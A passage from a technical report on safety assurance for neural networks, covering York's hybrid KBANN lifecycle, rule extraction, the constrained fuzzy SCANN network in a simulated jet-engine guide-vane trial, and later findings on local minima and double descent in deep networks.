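It assumes that the engineers know the hazards. The authors called a partial function realistic if all its hazards had been identified and mitigated, but nobody can be certain of that. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes how new hazards can enter as a specification develops. For example, engineers who add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay must then consider what happens if that system fails. The valve controller could have a similar problem if the tank's contents solidify when they get too cold, because opening the valve after every rejected reading would no longer be safe.

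Kurd and Kelly noted that for ordinary software, too, it is hard to show that all hazards have been identified and mitigated. They were aiming for assurance comparable to that of conventional software, so it would be unfair to reject the criteria because they cannot guarantee a complete list of hazards. A fairer test is whether engineers can analyse a network well enough to find the hazards they would have found in a program.

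### Partial but safe

The York researchers proposed certifying networks with incomplete specifications on a "partial-but-safe" basis, meaning that a network need not perform the whole desired function if the part it does perform is safe. For example, a network controlling a coolant valve and trained only on temperatures between 40 and 80 °C could qualify if a conventional program fully opened the valve at all other temperatures, although this would waste some coolant.

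This works for the valve because the system can detect when it has left the region the network covers, and it has a safe fallback there. The engineers can also express the main hazard as a limit on one output. The approach is well suited to controllers with a few inputs and a safe fallback.

Like a safety bag, this approach works less well for a network that has to detect danger. In the intensive care system, the missing part of the function might be a rare pattern that indicates the patient is deteriorating, so the only safe response to an unfamiliar pattern is to sound the alarm. If unfamiliar patterns are common, false alarms will become frequent again.

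## A safety lifecycle for hybrid networks, 2003

Kurd and Kelly's criteria set out how a network must behave, but not how to build one that meets them. In 2003 they presented a lifecycle for building such networks at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, and they later summarised it with Austin in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*. The lifecycle applies to hybrid networks. Experts write down what they know as rules, an algorithm turns the rules into a network, and training corrects the rules. Another algorithm then turns the trained network back into rules that a safety engineer can examine. Kurd and Kelly took this framework from Shavlik's *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (1992).

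They had found very few earlier lifecycles for networks in safety-related systems. These included the six-stage lifecycle from Aston and Rodvold's 1999 process, which was meant specifically for critical applications. They objected that Rodvold's process required a complete specification at the start, although developers often use networks because they cannot write one. They also objected that it relied heavily on documenting each phase and focused too much on time and memory. A fully documented network that responds within a millisecond can still switch on a heater at the wrong moment. The Aston lifecycle did not require a complete specification at the start, but it did not cover hazard studies.

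### Three levels and two rounds of learning

The lifecycle has three levels. At the symbolic level, people work only with rules. At the neural learning level, an algorithm adjusts the network using training examples. The translation level, between these two, contains the algorithms that insert rules into a network and extract them again. A project starts with rules, moves down to the neural level, returns to rules, and then repeats the cycle, so its path forms a W on a diagram.

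| Stage | Level | Safety activity |
|---|---|---|
| Determination of requirements | Symbolic | None yet |
| Sub-initial knowledge | Symbolic | Preliminary hazard identification, then functional hazard analysis |
| Initial knowledge | Symbolic, ready for insertion | The rules now include changes from the hazard analysis |
| Dynamic learning | Neural | Preliminary system safety assessment, between rounds of training |
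| Refined symbolic knowledge | Symbolic | Second functional hazard analysis |
| Static learning | Neural | Limits from the second analysis apply |
| Knowledge extraction | Translation, back to symbolic | Engineers can review how the rules have changed |

Suppose the chemical tank from the previous section also has a heater, and a network decides when to switch it on. The requirements are informal, and the York researchers expected them to be incomplete. Specialists then write the sub-initial knowledge as logical rules, such as a rule that the heater should be on if the tank is too cold, the stirrer is running and the coolant pump has not failed.

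In preliminary hazard identification, the engineers treat the network as a black box and identify possible hazards in the plant, such as the heater warming a tank that nothing can cool. In functional hazard analysis, they then examine how each rule could lead to such a hazard. They may add rules to prevent one, and they identify the most critical rules so that developers can collect extra training examples for them. The result is the initial knowledge, in a form that the insertion algorithm accepts.

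Dynamic learning can change the network's structure as well as its weights, for example by adding hidden units for new rules. Training runs in epochs, or single passes through the examples. Between epochs, the engineers extract the current rules and look for new hazards. If they find one, they can edit the rules or design new training examples to steer the learning.

Specialists may edit the refined rules again before reinserting them. Static learning then adjusts the network within fixed limits and cannot add or remove units. Because of these limits, the York researchers thought static learning could continue while the network was in service. Engineers could extract the rules at any time to see how the network had adapted to its surroundings.

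### Turning a rule into a unit

One version of the lifecycle used a network based on KBANN, a method that Towell and Shavlik developed at the University of Wisconsin and described in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994). KBANN gives each rule its own unit. For the heater, the rule is "A and B and not C imply D", where A means that the tank is too cold, B that the stirrer is running, C that the pump has failed, and D that the heater should be on. Each is 1 if true and 0 if false.

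Each condition that must be true gets a weight of 4, and each condition that must be false gets −4. Towell and Shavlik chose 4 because it worked well in their experiments. If P conditions must be true, the unit subtracts (P − ½) × 4 from the weighted sum, which here is 6. In the notation of the earlier networks, the bias is −6:

D = g(4A + 4B − 4C − 6)

Here g is the logistic function again. If the heater switches on when the output exceeds 0.5, the unit follows the rule exactly, because the sum is positive only when A and B are true and C is false.

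If two rules lead to the same conclusion, the algorithm gives each rule its own hidden unit and adds another unit, with weights of 4 and a bias of −2, that activates when either hidden unit does. Connecting all the conditions directly to one unit would not work, because half the conditions of one rule and half the conditions of the other could then activate it together.

KBANN also adds links with weights close to zero between units in neighbouring levels. These links have almost no effect at first, but training can strengthen them if the experts have left out a relevant condition. The rules cannot contain variables, as in "if any pump has failed", and they cannot depend on one another in a circle.

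A network built this way starts with confident answers, which makes its mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the unit outputs 0.88 when the target is 0. With the squared error from earlier in this report, the slope that drives the correction is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.09, because the logistic function is nearly flat at confident outputs. Towell and Shavlik therefore used another error measure, cross-entropy, for which the slope is the output minus the target, here 0.88, nearly ten times as large.

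### What the hazard analyst does with a changed rule

Suppose the pump's fault signal often gave false alarms while the developers collected data, and the operators sensibly kept heating. The signal would then look unimportant in the examples, and training might move its weight from −4 to −1. The outputs for three inputs would be as follows.

| Tank too cold (A) | Stirrer running (B) | Pump failed (C) | Output before training | Output after training |
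|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | g(2) = 0.88 | g(2) = 0.88 |
| Yes | No | No | g(−2) = 0.12 | g(−2) = 0.12 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | g(−2) = 0.12 | g(1) = 0.73 |

An algorithm extracts the new rule by looking for combinations of conditions that make the sum positive. A and B together contribute 8, and even after C subtracts 1, the total is more than 6. The failed pump therefore makes no difference, and the extracted rule is "A and B imply D".

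An analyst comparing the two rules would see that "not C" has disappeared. The network would now heat a tank it cannot cool, which is a hazard on the original list. The analyst could put the condition back and reinsert the rule, or ask for more training with examples of real pump failures.

Training changes the other weights as well as the faulty one. One gradient step of half the slope, on an example in which A, B and C are all true and the heater should be off, moves the weight for C from −1 to −1.37, but it also lowers the weights for A and B to 3.63 and the bias to −6.37. With a failed pump, the output drops from 0.73 to 0.39, so the heater stays off. But the output when heating is wanted also drops, from 0.88 to 0.71. A few more steps might disable the heater altogether unless the training set also included examples in which it should be on. The analyst therefore has to extract and review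 the rules again after each round.

Editing the rule is quicker, but it doesn't explain why the data contradicted it. In this case the signal does not reliably show that the pump has failed, and the best remedy may be a better sensor. If the developers restored the rule, the network would not heat during any false alarm, and operators might disconnect the signal.

At the end of dynamic learning, the engineers may still not know whether the rules cover everything the network should do. The lifecycle allows certification on the partial-but-safe basis described earlier, provided they have dealt with the hazards in the rules they have. KBANN makes the effects of a missing rule fairly easy to predict before training, because an output unit stays close to 0 when no rule applies. For example, if A, B and C are all false, the heater's output is g(−6), or about 0.002.

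This suits a heater, which is normally safe when off, but not an alarm, which would stay silent wherever a rule was missing. Training can also change how the network responds to cases that no rule covers, so the designer cannot rely on the initial behaviour alone.

### Limits on learning in service

The second functional hazard analysis considers possible future changes. For the version based on KBANN, the analyst asks what would happen if learning added, removed or inverted a condition in a rule. For example, if it removed "the tank is too cold", the heater would keep running in a hot tank, and if it inverted "the pump has not failed", the heater would run only when the pump had failed.

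Checking every possible change individually becomes impractical as the number of signals grows. A rule can require, forbid or ignore each available signal, so three signals give 27 possible rules and ten give 59,049. The analyst needs to exclude whole groups of rules at once, such as every rule that permits heating when the pump has failed.

The engineers then express these exclusions as limits on the network's parameters. Suppose they keep the weights for A and B between 3.5 and 4.5, keep the weight for C at or below −3.5, fix the bias at −6 and hold all other links at zero. With a failed pump, the largest possible sum is 4.5 + 4.5 − 3.5 − 6 = −0.5, and the output cannot exceed 0.38. This calculation covers every set of weights the network could learn in service, so later training cannot remove the safeguard. Each weight needs its own limit because the hazard depends on the sum, and a weight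 of −3.5 for C would not be enough if the weights for A and B could each rise to 5.

The calculation is convincing, but the heater can learn almost nothing. Every permitted set of weights gives the same on-or-off decision, so learning can change the size of the output but not when the heater runs. A useful controller would need some quantity that could safely vary, such as the temperature that counts as "too cold". The lifecycle's second version used more quantitative rules of this kind. Kurd and Kelly (2007) pointed out in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* that the original lifecycle had not specified a network in detail, so they developed a fuzzy one.

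### Whether experts can write the rules

The lifecycle depends on people who can express a useful part of the task as rules. Towell and Shavlik's experiments give some reason for optimism, because even poor rules can help. One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes. Rules that a colleague took from the biological literature recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data. But when the researchers inserted these rules into a network, it needed only about 15 training examples to bring its error rate within five percentage points of its rate after 80. An ordinary network needed more than 50 examples to come as close to its own final rate.

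The hybrid network's advantage shrank as the training data increased. Another DNA task was to find the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it removes. On this task, the hybrid network did two percentage points worse than an ordinary one when both were trained on the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suggested that the initial rules might have prevented the hybrid network from finding a very different solution.

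They also deliberately damaged the promoter rules to see how much error the method could tolerate. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, and the hybrid network still beat an ordinary one when there was one irrelevant condition for every two original ones. Reversing conditions did more harm, and when about 30% were reversed, the hybrid network did worse than an ordinary one. The researchers advised including a rule that might be useful, but saying nothing rather than something completely false.

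This tolerance concerns average accuracy, and a safety engineer has to be more careful. Suppose the experts wrongly write "C" instead of "not C" in the heater rule, and the training data contain no pump failures. If the network never heats as a result, it will soon receive corrections from the training examples. But if a separate rule handles normal heating, nothing in the data will contradict the faulty rule, and it will remain until a pump fails. Here the first hazard analysis is more useful than the training, because an engineer can recognise the mistake without having seen an example of it.

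Wrong rules can also prevent learning. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993), the same researchers tested 15 slightly incorrect versions of the known correct rule for an artificial problem. In seven cases, the network got stuck in a local minimum and could not learn even its training examples. An ordinary network with random starting weights could learn the problem reliably from 47% of the possible examples.

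For some tasks, such as the face recognition that Partridge and Yates had mentioned, experts may have no suitable rules to offer. The lifecycle's authors suggested that developers could use image filters instead. A filter that finds edges has a clear meaning, but a hazard analyst would still need to know how a missing edge could lead to a wrong identification.

### How faithfully the extracted rules describe the network

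Safety engineers can rely on extracted rules only if the rules describe what the network does. In their 1993 paper, Towell and Shavlik compared two extraction methods on the DNA tasks. The first, SUBSET, searches each unit's incoming links for sets strong enough to activate the unit, much as in the heater example.

Their own method, MofN, groups links with similar weights and replaces each weight with the group's average. It then removes groups that make no difference, readjusts the biases and writes the result as a rule, often of the form "at least M of these N conditions". In one of their examples, a unit has three links with an average weight of 6.1 and four with an average of 1.1. If the unit subtracts 11, two strong links contribute 12.2, which is enough to activate it, while one strong link and all four weak ones contribute only 10.5. The method can therefore discard the weak links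 and give the rule "at least two of these three".

The researchers measured fidelity, the proportion of training examples for which the rules and the network gave the same answer.

| Method | Gene boundaries | Promoters |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSET, all examples | 86% | 87% |
| MofN, all examples | 93% | 99% |
| MofN, only examples the network got wrong | 31% | 10% |

The last row shows that when the network made a mistake, the MofN rules usually gave a different answer, so a hazard analyst reading the rules would have missed most of the network's errors. High overall fidelity hides this because the network got most training examples right.

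One likely cause is the many low-weight links that the extracted rules leave out. Towell and Shavlik explained that the combined effect of these links generally accounts for such differences. Suppose the original heater unit also has ten links with weights of 0.3 to other signals in the plant, and no training example has more than six of those signals on. Six signals add only 1.8, too little to change any decision, so MofN removes the whole group. The extracted rule still forbids heating with a failed pump. But if all ten signals come on in service, they raise the original unit's sum by 3, from −2 to 1, and the heater starts despite the failed pump.

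MofN removes the group because it partly relies on the training examples to decide which links matter. This is reasonable for a short description of normal behaviour, but a safety case also needs to cover unusual combinations.

The W shape reduces the problem because the developers rebuild the network from the refined rules before it enters service. Inserting rules is much more reliable than extracting them. KBANN networks initially make the same classifications as the rules inserted into them, so anything the first extraction missed disappears when the developers start a new network from the reviewed rules. The new network may be less accurate if the missing links were useful. On the promoter task, at least, the MofN rules were about as accurate on new examples as the networks they came from.

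Static learning can bring the problem back by strengthening weak links again in the rebuilt network. The engineers could prevent this by fixing those links at zero, as in the heater calculation, or by including their combined effect in the limits. They should then be able to rely on the limits without trusting every later extraction.

A unit's name can also become misleading. Extracted rules use the names experts gave the original units, which assumes that training does not significantly change their meaning. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable, but a network without a unit for some important concept may adapt an existing one to represent it. If the heater network has a unit called "cooling available" but none for coolant temperature, training may make that unit respond to both. An analyst should therefore read the rule that activates the unit rather than rely on its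 name.

### The cost of extraction and review

The number of sets that SUBSET might search doubles with every additional link. A unit with 20 incoming links has about a million sets, and one with 40 has about a trillion. The promoter network had 228 inputs and around 3,000 links, so a complete search was infeasible, and the researchers had to limit how many rules the method could find. Even with that limit, it produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules for gene boundaries. Towell and Shavlik also cited earlier work by Saito and Nakano on medical diagnosis. That work allowed at most four conditions per rule and still produced more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

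These totals matter because the lifecycle calls for repeated reviews. If an engineer spends two minutes on each rule, reviewing 322 rules takes almost eleven hours, and reviewing them after each of 20 rounds of training takes more than five working weeks. This doesn't include time to consider how the rules interact. The 322 rules form 51,681 pairs. Software can check the pairs for logical contradictions, but an engineer has to judge whether two individually sensible rules could be dangerous together.

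MofN was much faster and gave far fewer rules. For a promoter network trained on all the examples, it produced nine rules with only 36 pairs. But several of these were hard to read. One applied only if 3.8 times the number of matches with one DNA pattern, plus 3.0 times the matches with a second, minus 3.0 times the matches with a third, exceeded 10. A biologist might recognise this as a scoring system, and it is easier to understand than 3,000 weights. But a hazard analyst can't assign a single effect to removing one condition from such a rule, because the result depends on how many of the others hold. Towell and Shavlik called the promoter rules "somewhat murky" and were not completely satisfied with how easy they were to understand.

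## A constrained fuzzy network and its trial on aero-engine control, 2004 to 2007

The KBANN-based version of the lifecycle could express a rule for switching a heater on or off, but many controllers have to set an output on a continuous scale. For these, the York researchers used the fuzzy self-organising map, a network that Ojala had described in a 1994 master's thesis at Tampere University of Technology. They limited what its rules could become and called the result a Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network, or SCANN. They wanted it to keep learning after certification, and by 2007 Kurd and Kelly claimed that it allowed certified learning in highly critical roles.

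### From fuzzy rules to a single output

A fuzzy set is one to which an input can partly belong. Take a fan that cools a cabinet of electronics, with two rules: if the cabinet is warm, run at 20 revolutions per second, and if it is hot, run at 40. Membership of "warm" rises from 0 at 20 °C to 1 at 40 °C, then falls back to 0 at 60 °C. Membership of "hot" rises from 0 at 40 °C to 1 at 60 °C and is back to 0 at 80 °C. For a triangular set like these, with left edge l, peak c and right edge r, the membership of an input x is

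μ(x) = (x − l)/(c − l) between l and c

μ(x) = (r − x)/(r − c) between c and r

and zero everywhere else. A cabinet at 55 °C is therefore warm to the degree 0.25 and hot to the degree 0.75. Each rule counts in proportion to its membership, so the fan runs at

y = (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 40) / (0.25 + 0.75) = 35

SCANN does this in six layers. The first passes on the inputs and the second calculates the memberships. If a rule has several conditions, such as "hot and humid", the third layer combines their memberships by multiplying them or taking the smallest. The fourth divides each result by the total, which gives weights wᵢ that add up to one. The fifth works out each rule's output, which can be a straight-line function of the inputs instead of a fixed number:

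yᵢ = aᵢ₀ + aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ

The last layer calculates the weighted average, y = Σ wᵢyᵢ.

An engineer can interpret all these parameters, unlike the weights of an ordinary network. The edges of a set show where a rule applies, and the coefficients show what the rule does there.

Training alternates between two phases. In one, the algorithm keeps the sets fixed and adjusts the rule outputs by gradient descent. In the other, it keeps the outputs fixed and moves the sets using a modified form of learning vector quantisation, a method that shifts stored reference points in response to examples. A separate algorithm can add new rules. Without restrictions, training could lower the speed in the fan's "hot" rule to 5 revolutions per second, or move that rule's set away from the temperatures it should cover.

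### What the constraints rule out

In *Exploiting Safety Constraints in Fuzzy Self-organising Maps for Safety Critical Applications* (2004), Kurd, Kelly and Austin set limits on where the edges of each rule's fuzzy set could move and on the rule's output. Suppose the "warm" rule's output must stay between 18 and 22, and the "hot" rule's between 36 and 42. The fan's speed then stays between 18 and 42 at every temperature the rules cover, whatever the network learns.

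The proof is short. The weights are never negative and they add up to one. Every active rule has an output of at least 18, so

Σ wᵢyᵢ ≥ Σ wᵢ × 18 = 18 × Σ wᵢ = 18

and by the same reasoning the average is at most 42. The number of rules and the shape of the sets make no difference, but both conditions on the weights do. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 also add up to one, yet they would turn outputs of 20 and 40 into 50. The output weights of a multi-layer perceptron can be negative, so limiting what its hidden units produce gives no such simple guarantee.

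The limits are tighter at any given temperature. With the sets in their current positions, the speed at 55 °C must lie between 31.5 and 37. At 60 °C only the "hot" rule is active, so the speed must lie between 36 and 42. A single range of 18 to 42 on the final output would let the fan run at 18 in a hot cabinet, which the separate limits prevent.

But the proof does not apply to temperatures that no rule covers. At 85 °C both memberships are zero, and the network would have to divide zero by zero. SCANN therefore needs further constraints, which Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, matched to the failure modes they prevent:

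| Failure mode | Constraints |
|---|---|
| The output is too high or too low | Each rule's output stays within its range, and the edges of each set stay within theirs |
| A valid input produces no output | Every valid input belongs to at least one set, and every rule overlaps another |
| An invalid input produces an output | No set covers inputs outside the valid region |
| The output changes too quickly, too slowly or in the wrong direction | Each rule's slope has limits, no rule lies wholly inside another, no more than two rules overlap at once, and a controlled transition replaces the average |
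| Learning makes a safe output unsafe | The learning algorithm discards any change that would break a constraint |

Rules with overlapping sets must also have overlapping output ranges. The fan's ranges of 18 to 22 and 36 to 42 keep the speed within its limits but fail this requirement. Ranges of 18 to 30 and 28 to 42 would meet it. Overlap is presumably required because a gap between the ranges forces the output to change wherever one rule replaces the other.

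The handover is also why SCANN cannot always use an average. Each of the fan's rules has a constant output, and so a slope of zero. But between 40 and 60 °C the speed climbs from 20 to 40 revolutions per second, or about one for each degree. If learning narrowed the overlap to two degrees, the speed would climb by ten for each degree, even though neither rule's slope had changed.

Where the rate of change matters, SCANN replaces the average with a transition function that must obey the rate limit across the whole overlap. If the limit is two revolutions per second for each degree, a rise of 20 revolutions per second needs an overlap of at least ten degrees. The proof for averages no longer applies directly, but a transition that only rises or only falls stays between its two end values, so the output remains within the same overall range.

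### Learning inside the limits

While the network is in service, the learning algorithm tries each change on a temporary copy of the parameters. If the copy satisfies every constraint, it replaces the working version. If not, the algorithm rejects the copy but keeps the training example and tries it again later, when the learning steps are smaller.

A faulty sensor might give the fan controller a target of 45 at 55 °C, where the current output is 35. With the squared error used for the earlier networks, the slopes for the two rule outputs are −10 × 0.25 = −2.5 and −10 × 0.75 = −7.5. A step of half the slope would move the outputs from 20 and 40 to 21.25 and 43.75. The second is above its limit of 42, so the algorithm rejects the change. When the step has shrunk to a fifth of the slope, the same example gives 20.5 and 41.5, both allowed, and the speed at 55 °C rises from 35 to 36.25. Another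 step of a fifth of the slope would take the "hot" rule's output above 42, so the algorithm would reject it.

If the first version of the network satisfies the constraints and no accepted change breaks them, every later version satisfies them too, regardless of the quality of the training data. Bad data, such as the faulty sensor's readings here, can still make the controller perform worse within the constraints.

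Kurd and Kelly also proposed keeping a log of rejected changes. A long run of rejections could mean that the training examples are poor or that the equipment has changed. For example, an actuator might no longer move a part to the position the controller commands. Maintenance staff could use the log to decide when to inspect the equipment.

### Scheduling the guide vanes of a jet engine

Nabney and Cressy (1996), in *Neural network control of a gas turbine*, had already used neural networks to control a simulated airliner engine, with several controllers that governed its thrust and kept its variables in safe regions. The York trial had a narrower task, in which SCANN replaced the function that sets the angle of the inlet guide vanes. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, funded the work and provided the computer model of the Rolls-Royce Spey engine used in the trial.

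These vanes turn the incoming air so that it meets the rotating blades of the compressor at a suitable angle. If the angle is wrong, the compressor can stall and the engine can surge, with violent pulsations of air passing through it. A surge can make the engine lose thrust or destroy it. The conventional schedule sets the vanes according to the speed of the high-pressure shaft, expressed as a percentage. It holds them at 32° below 78% and at 10° above 91%. Between those speeds, the angle falls linearly by about 1.7° for each percentage point. This schedule reduces the risk of surge but may not give the best performance.

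In the first hazard analysis of their lifecycle, the researchers applied guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" to the vane angle and its rate of change. The results were rather coarse. Nearly every deviation had the same possible consequences: stall, surge and overheated turbine blades. The only other one was that too large an angle could make a shaft run too fast.

The second analysis took one rule at a time and turned each deviation into a constraint. For the low-speed rule, "more" led to an upper limit of 32° and "less" to a lower limit of 25.3°. Applying "more" to the rate of change led to the requirement that the angle stay constant.

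The network started with only two rules, for low and very high speeds, because the lifecycle is meant to cope with incomplete knowledge. The researchers trained it on 91 evenly spaced samples of the conventional schedule and allowed no more than four rules, so that people could still understand them. Training added a medium-speed rule and a high-speed rule. After analysing these for hazards as well, the researchers had a full set of limits:

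| Rule | Limits on shaft speed | Limits on vane angle | Change in angle per percentage point of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.9% to 77% | 25.3° to 32° | None |
| Medium | 70% to 83% | 17° to 30° | Falls by 1° to 2° |
| High | 80% to 91% | 9.87° to 20° | Falls by 1° to 2° |
| Very high | 88% to 115.1% | 9.87° to 15° | None |

The values at the two ends are odd because membership is zero at the edge of a set. Valid speeds run from 20% to 115%, so a set that began at exactly 20% would leave that speed uncovered.

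The new limits exposed faults in what the network had just learned. For instance, its medium-speed rule began at 60%, although the limit was now 70%. The researchers trained the network further until no faults remained.

The hazard analysis identified the kinds of limit each rule needed, but not their values. Kurd and Kelly took the values from example safety requirements, and warned that these did not represent a real engine because QinetiQ's model contained intentional inaccuracies. They thought the values would be available for a real engine, since modern engines already have requirements of this kind for checking their control software. That is plausible for an established part like the guide vanes, which already have a certified controller. But a developer who uses a network because nobody has solved the problem before would have no such requirements to use.

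### What the simulation showed

The researchers then trained the constrained network on four sets of 91 examples. The first set reproduced the conventional schedule, and the second reproduced one they had tuned by hand to give more thrust. The third and fourth contained hazardous examples, and for the fourth the researchers also made the learning steps so large that training never converged. They tested each trained network on the engine model in what they considered the worst case, a large acceleration followed by a large deceleration.

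A surge margin measures how far the engine is from surging, so a larger margin is safer.

| Measure | Requirement | Conventional schedule | Tuned for thrust | Hazardous data | Hazardous data, unstable training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure surge margin | At least 5% | 6.96% | 5.19% | 7.39% | 5.17% |
| Low-pressure surge margin | At least 5% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 10.51% | 9.48% |
| Turbine blade temperature | At most 1,713 °C | 1,558 °C | 1,559 °C | 1,544 °C | 1,559 °C |
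| High-pressure shaft speed | At most 101% | 100.5% | 100.5% | 100.6% | 100.5% |
| Low-pressure shaft speed | At most 101% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 89.29% | 91.9% |

All four versions met every requirement. With the tuned schedule, average thrust rose 6%, from 20.1 to 21.3 kilonewtons. But the high-pressure surge margin fell from 1.96 to 0.19 percentage points above the requirement, so the extra thrust used up nine-tenths of the spare margin. The engine model contained deliberate inaccuracies, so a margin this small doesn't show that a real engine would be safe.

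The researchers found the better schedule by hand, and the network learned to reproduce it. This shows that the constraints left enough freedom for a useful improvement, but a conventional controller could have used the same schedule.

The runs with hazardous data are more relevant to safety because they tested whether the constraints would hold against bad examples. The constraints held, and the engine stayed within its limits. But without a comparison with an unconstrained network that learned the same data, the results don't show how far the engine would otherwise have exceeded those limits. The tests also used an engine without wear, although adapting to a worn engine was one of the main reasons for letting the network learn in service.

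### The number of rules

The guide-vane controller needs only four rules because it has one input. For a controller with several inputs, the method creates a rule for every combination of their fuzzy sets, so k sets on each of n inputs require kⁿ rules. With five sets on each input, two inputs require 25 rules, three require 125, and ten require 9,765,625.

Readable rules are of little use when there are so many. An engineer who spent two minutes on each rule and worked 40 hours a week would take more than 150 years to review them all once. Each rule would also need its own limits, and would have eleven coefficients if its output were a linear function.

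Developers could leave out combinations they believe will never occur, such as high fuel flow with a stationary shaft. This makes the table smaller but leaves gaps, and a failure may produce a combination that never occurs in a healthy engine. They could also use fewer sets, but even two sets on each of ten inputs give 1,024 rules, and each rule then has to cover a much wider range of conditions.

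The constraints on the rate of change are even harder to extend. With one input, the designer can arrange the sets so that at most two rules are active at once. On a grid with two inputs, four rules are active wherever the sets overlap in both directions, and with ten inputs up to 1,024 can be active. A limit of two overlapping rules therefore suits only a controller with one input, and the transition function, which leads from one rule's output to another's, would need a new definition.

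Using a separate single-input controller for each of the fuel flow, the guide vanes and the exhaust nozzle would not avoid the problem, because these affect one another through the engine. Kurd and colleagues later accepted that engineers cannot consider one adaptive controller independently of the others. Three controllers could each stay within their limits and still cause a surge together. To prevent this, engineers would have to set the limits for all three jointly, which brings back the many combinations that separate controllers were supposed to avoid.

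### Who sets the safe range

Even for a single input, the guarantee depends on people choosing the right numbers. If the electronics in the cabinet need a fan speed of at least 38 when hot, a lower limit of 36 lets the network learn a hazardous speed without breaking any constraint. The proof would still be valid, but for the wrong range. SCANN's output is also safe only if its input is correct. Kurd and Kelly analysed what could go wrong with the shaft speed reading but left its correction outside the network, so a stuck speed sensor would defeat SCANN, as the stuck thermometer defeated the valve controller.

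They called their constraints more powerful and practical than a conventional safety monitor, arguing that such monitors make little provision for functions that adapt. For the guide vanes, the advantage is smaller than this suggests, because a safety bag like the one suggested for ignition angles could enforce much the same limits on any network. SCANN's advantage over a safety bag is that engineers can read what it has learned. An ordinary network behind an external monitor could keep learning bad settings unnoticed while the monitor corrected more and more of its outputs.

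Limits on an output, whether inside the network or outside it, detect only the errors that cross them. Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla tested simple output checks on thousands of ordinary programs from a programming contest. Their study appeared in the same conference volume as the engine study, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*, edited by Winther, Gran and Dahll in 2005. The checks worked well on very unreliable programs, but for groups of programs with average failure rates between one in 10,000 and one in 100, they reduced failures by a factor of less than two on average. Most of the remaining wrong answers looked plausible. The figures do not carry over directly to SCANN, because these were general checks on mathematical problems and SCANN's limits come from an analysis of hazards. But a vane angle can also be within its limits and still be wrong for the state of the engine.

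The right limits may also change during a flight. In their 2009 paper, Kurd and colleagues gave the example of an aircraft about to collide with something. In normal operation the engine should keep its surge margins at or above 6.6%, but to avoid the collision it would be reasonable to accept margins as low as 1% in return for maximum thrust. Limits that enforce the 6.6% minimum would prevent the controller from doing this, and might make an accident more likely.

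To remedy this, the researchers proposed a system that would revise the limits in flight. It would use a detailed model of the engine to predict the effect of new settings, then switch the controllers over gradually to avoid sudden movements. This gives up SCANN's main attraction, that engineers can check the limits before the engine enters service. The safety of each new set of limits would depend on the model's accuracy, and the researchers acknowledged that much work remained.

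Neither the 2005 study nor the 2009 paper reports a certified SCANN or a trial on a real engine. The published evidence that the method works for engine control therefore comes from one single-input function in one simulated engine.

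## Deep networks and the diagnoses about training, data and unfamiliar inputs

During the 2010s researchers turned to deep networks, which have many layers and often millions or billions of weights. Most of the 1990s worries about training and data still apply, because these networks also learn from examples. But their size affected training more than anyone at Aston or York had reason to expect.

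### Local minima in large networks

Nabney and colleagues warned that training could stop at a poor local minimum and leave a network that failed its specification. According to *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014), the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s trained so unreliably that many researchers moved to simpler methods. But people who trained larger networks noticed that repeated runs gave very similar test results, even though the error had many local minima.

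A likely explanation is that poor minima become rare as networks grow. A point where the error has no slope is a minimum only if the error rises in every direction from it. If the error falls in one direction, the point is a saddle point, and training can continue downhill. Suppose that at a zero-slope point with a high error, the error rises in each direction with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With 31 weights, as in the fusion network described earlier, the point is a minimum about 4% of the time. With 1,000 weights, the probability is about 10⁻⁴⁶.

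Real directions are not independent. Choromanska and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a simplified network using results from the physics of disordered magnets. Their experiments agreed with it: small networks sometimes ended in a poor minimum, but the probability dropped quickly as network size increased. *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks* (Soudry and Hoffer, 2017) proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer, though only for random inputs drawn from a bell curve and in the limit of very many examples.

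Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, caution that nobody has verified the magnet theory's assumptions for practical networks. They add that networks with more than three layers can have flat saddle points, which may be harder to escape during training. So there is no proof that a particular deep network will train well. This matters less to a safety assessor than it might seem, because the developer can see the high training error of a network stuck at a poor minimum.

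### Overfitting and double descent

Nabney and colleagues associated overfitting with complex models, and wrote that a network which fits its training data perfectly usually generalises poorly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that this holds only up to a certain model size. As a developer adds parameters, the error on new data first falls and then rises, as Nabney and colleagues would have predicted. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit every training example. With still more parameters the error falls again, often below its earlier minimum, in a pattern called double descent.

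Belkin and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, keeping the weights of its hidden units random and fixed. With 10,000 adjustable parameters, the network fitted all the training images but was useless on new ones. With many more parameters, it did better on new images than the best of the small networks.

At the threshold, the model has no spare weights, so matching awkward examples requires large ones. If an example's only feature is 0.1, a target of 1 requires a weight of 10, which will also produce large outputs for other inputs. With 100 such features, a weight of 0.1 on each is enough. Beyond the threshold, many sets of weights fit the data, and training tends to find one with small weights, which gives a smoother function. When Belkin and colleagues fitted curves to ten points, the overall size of the weights was 695 with 40 hidden units and 159 with 4,000.

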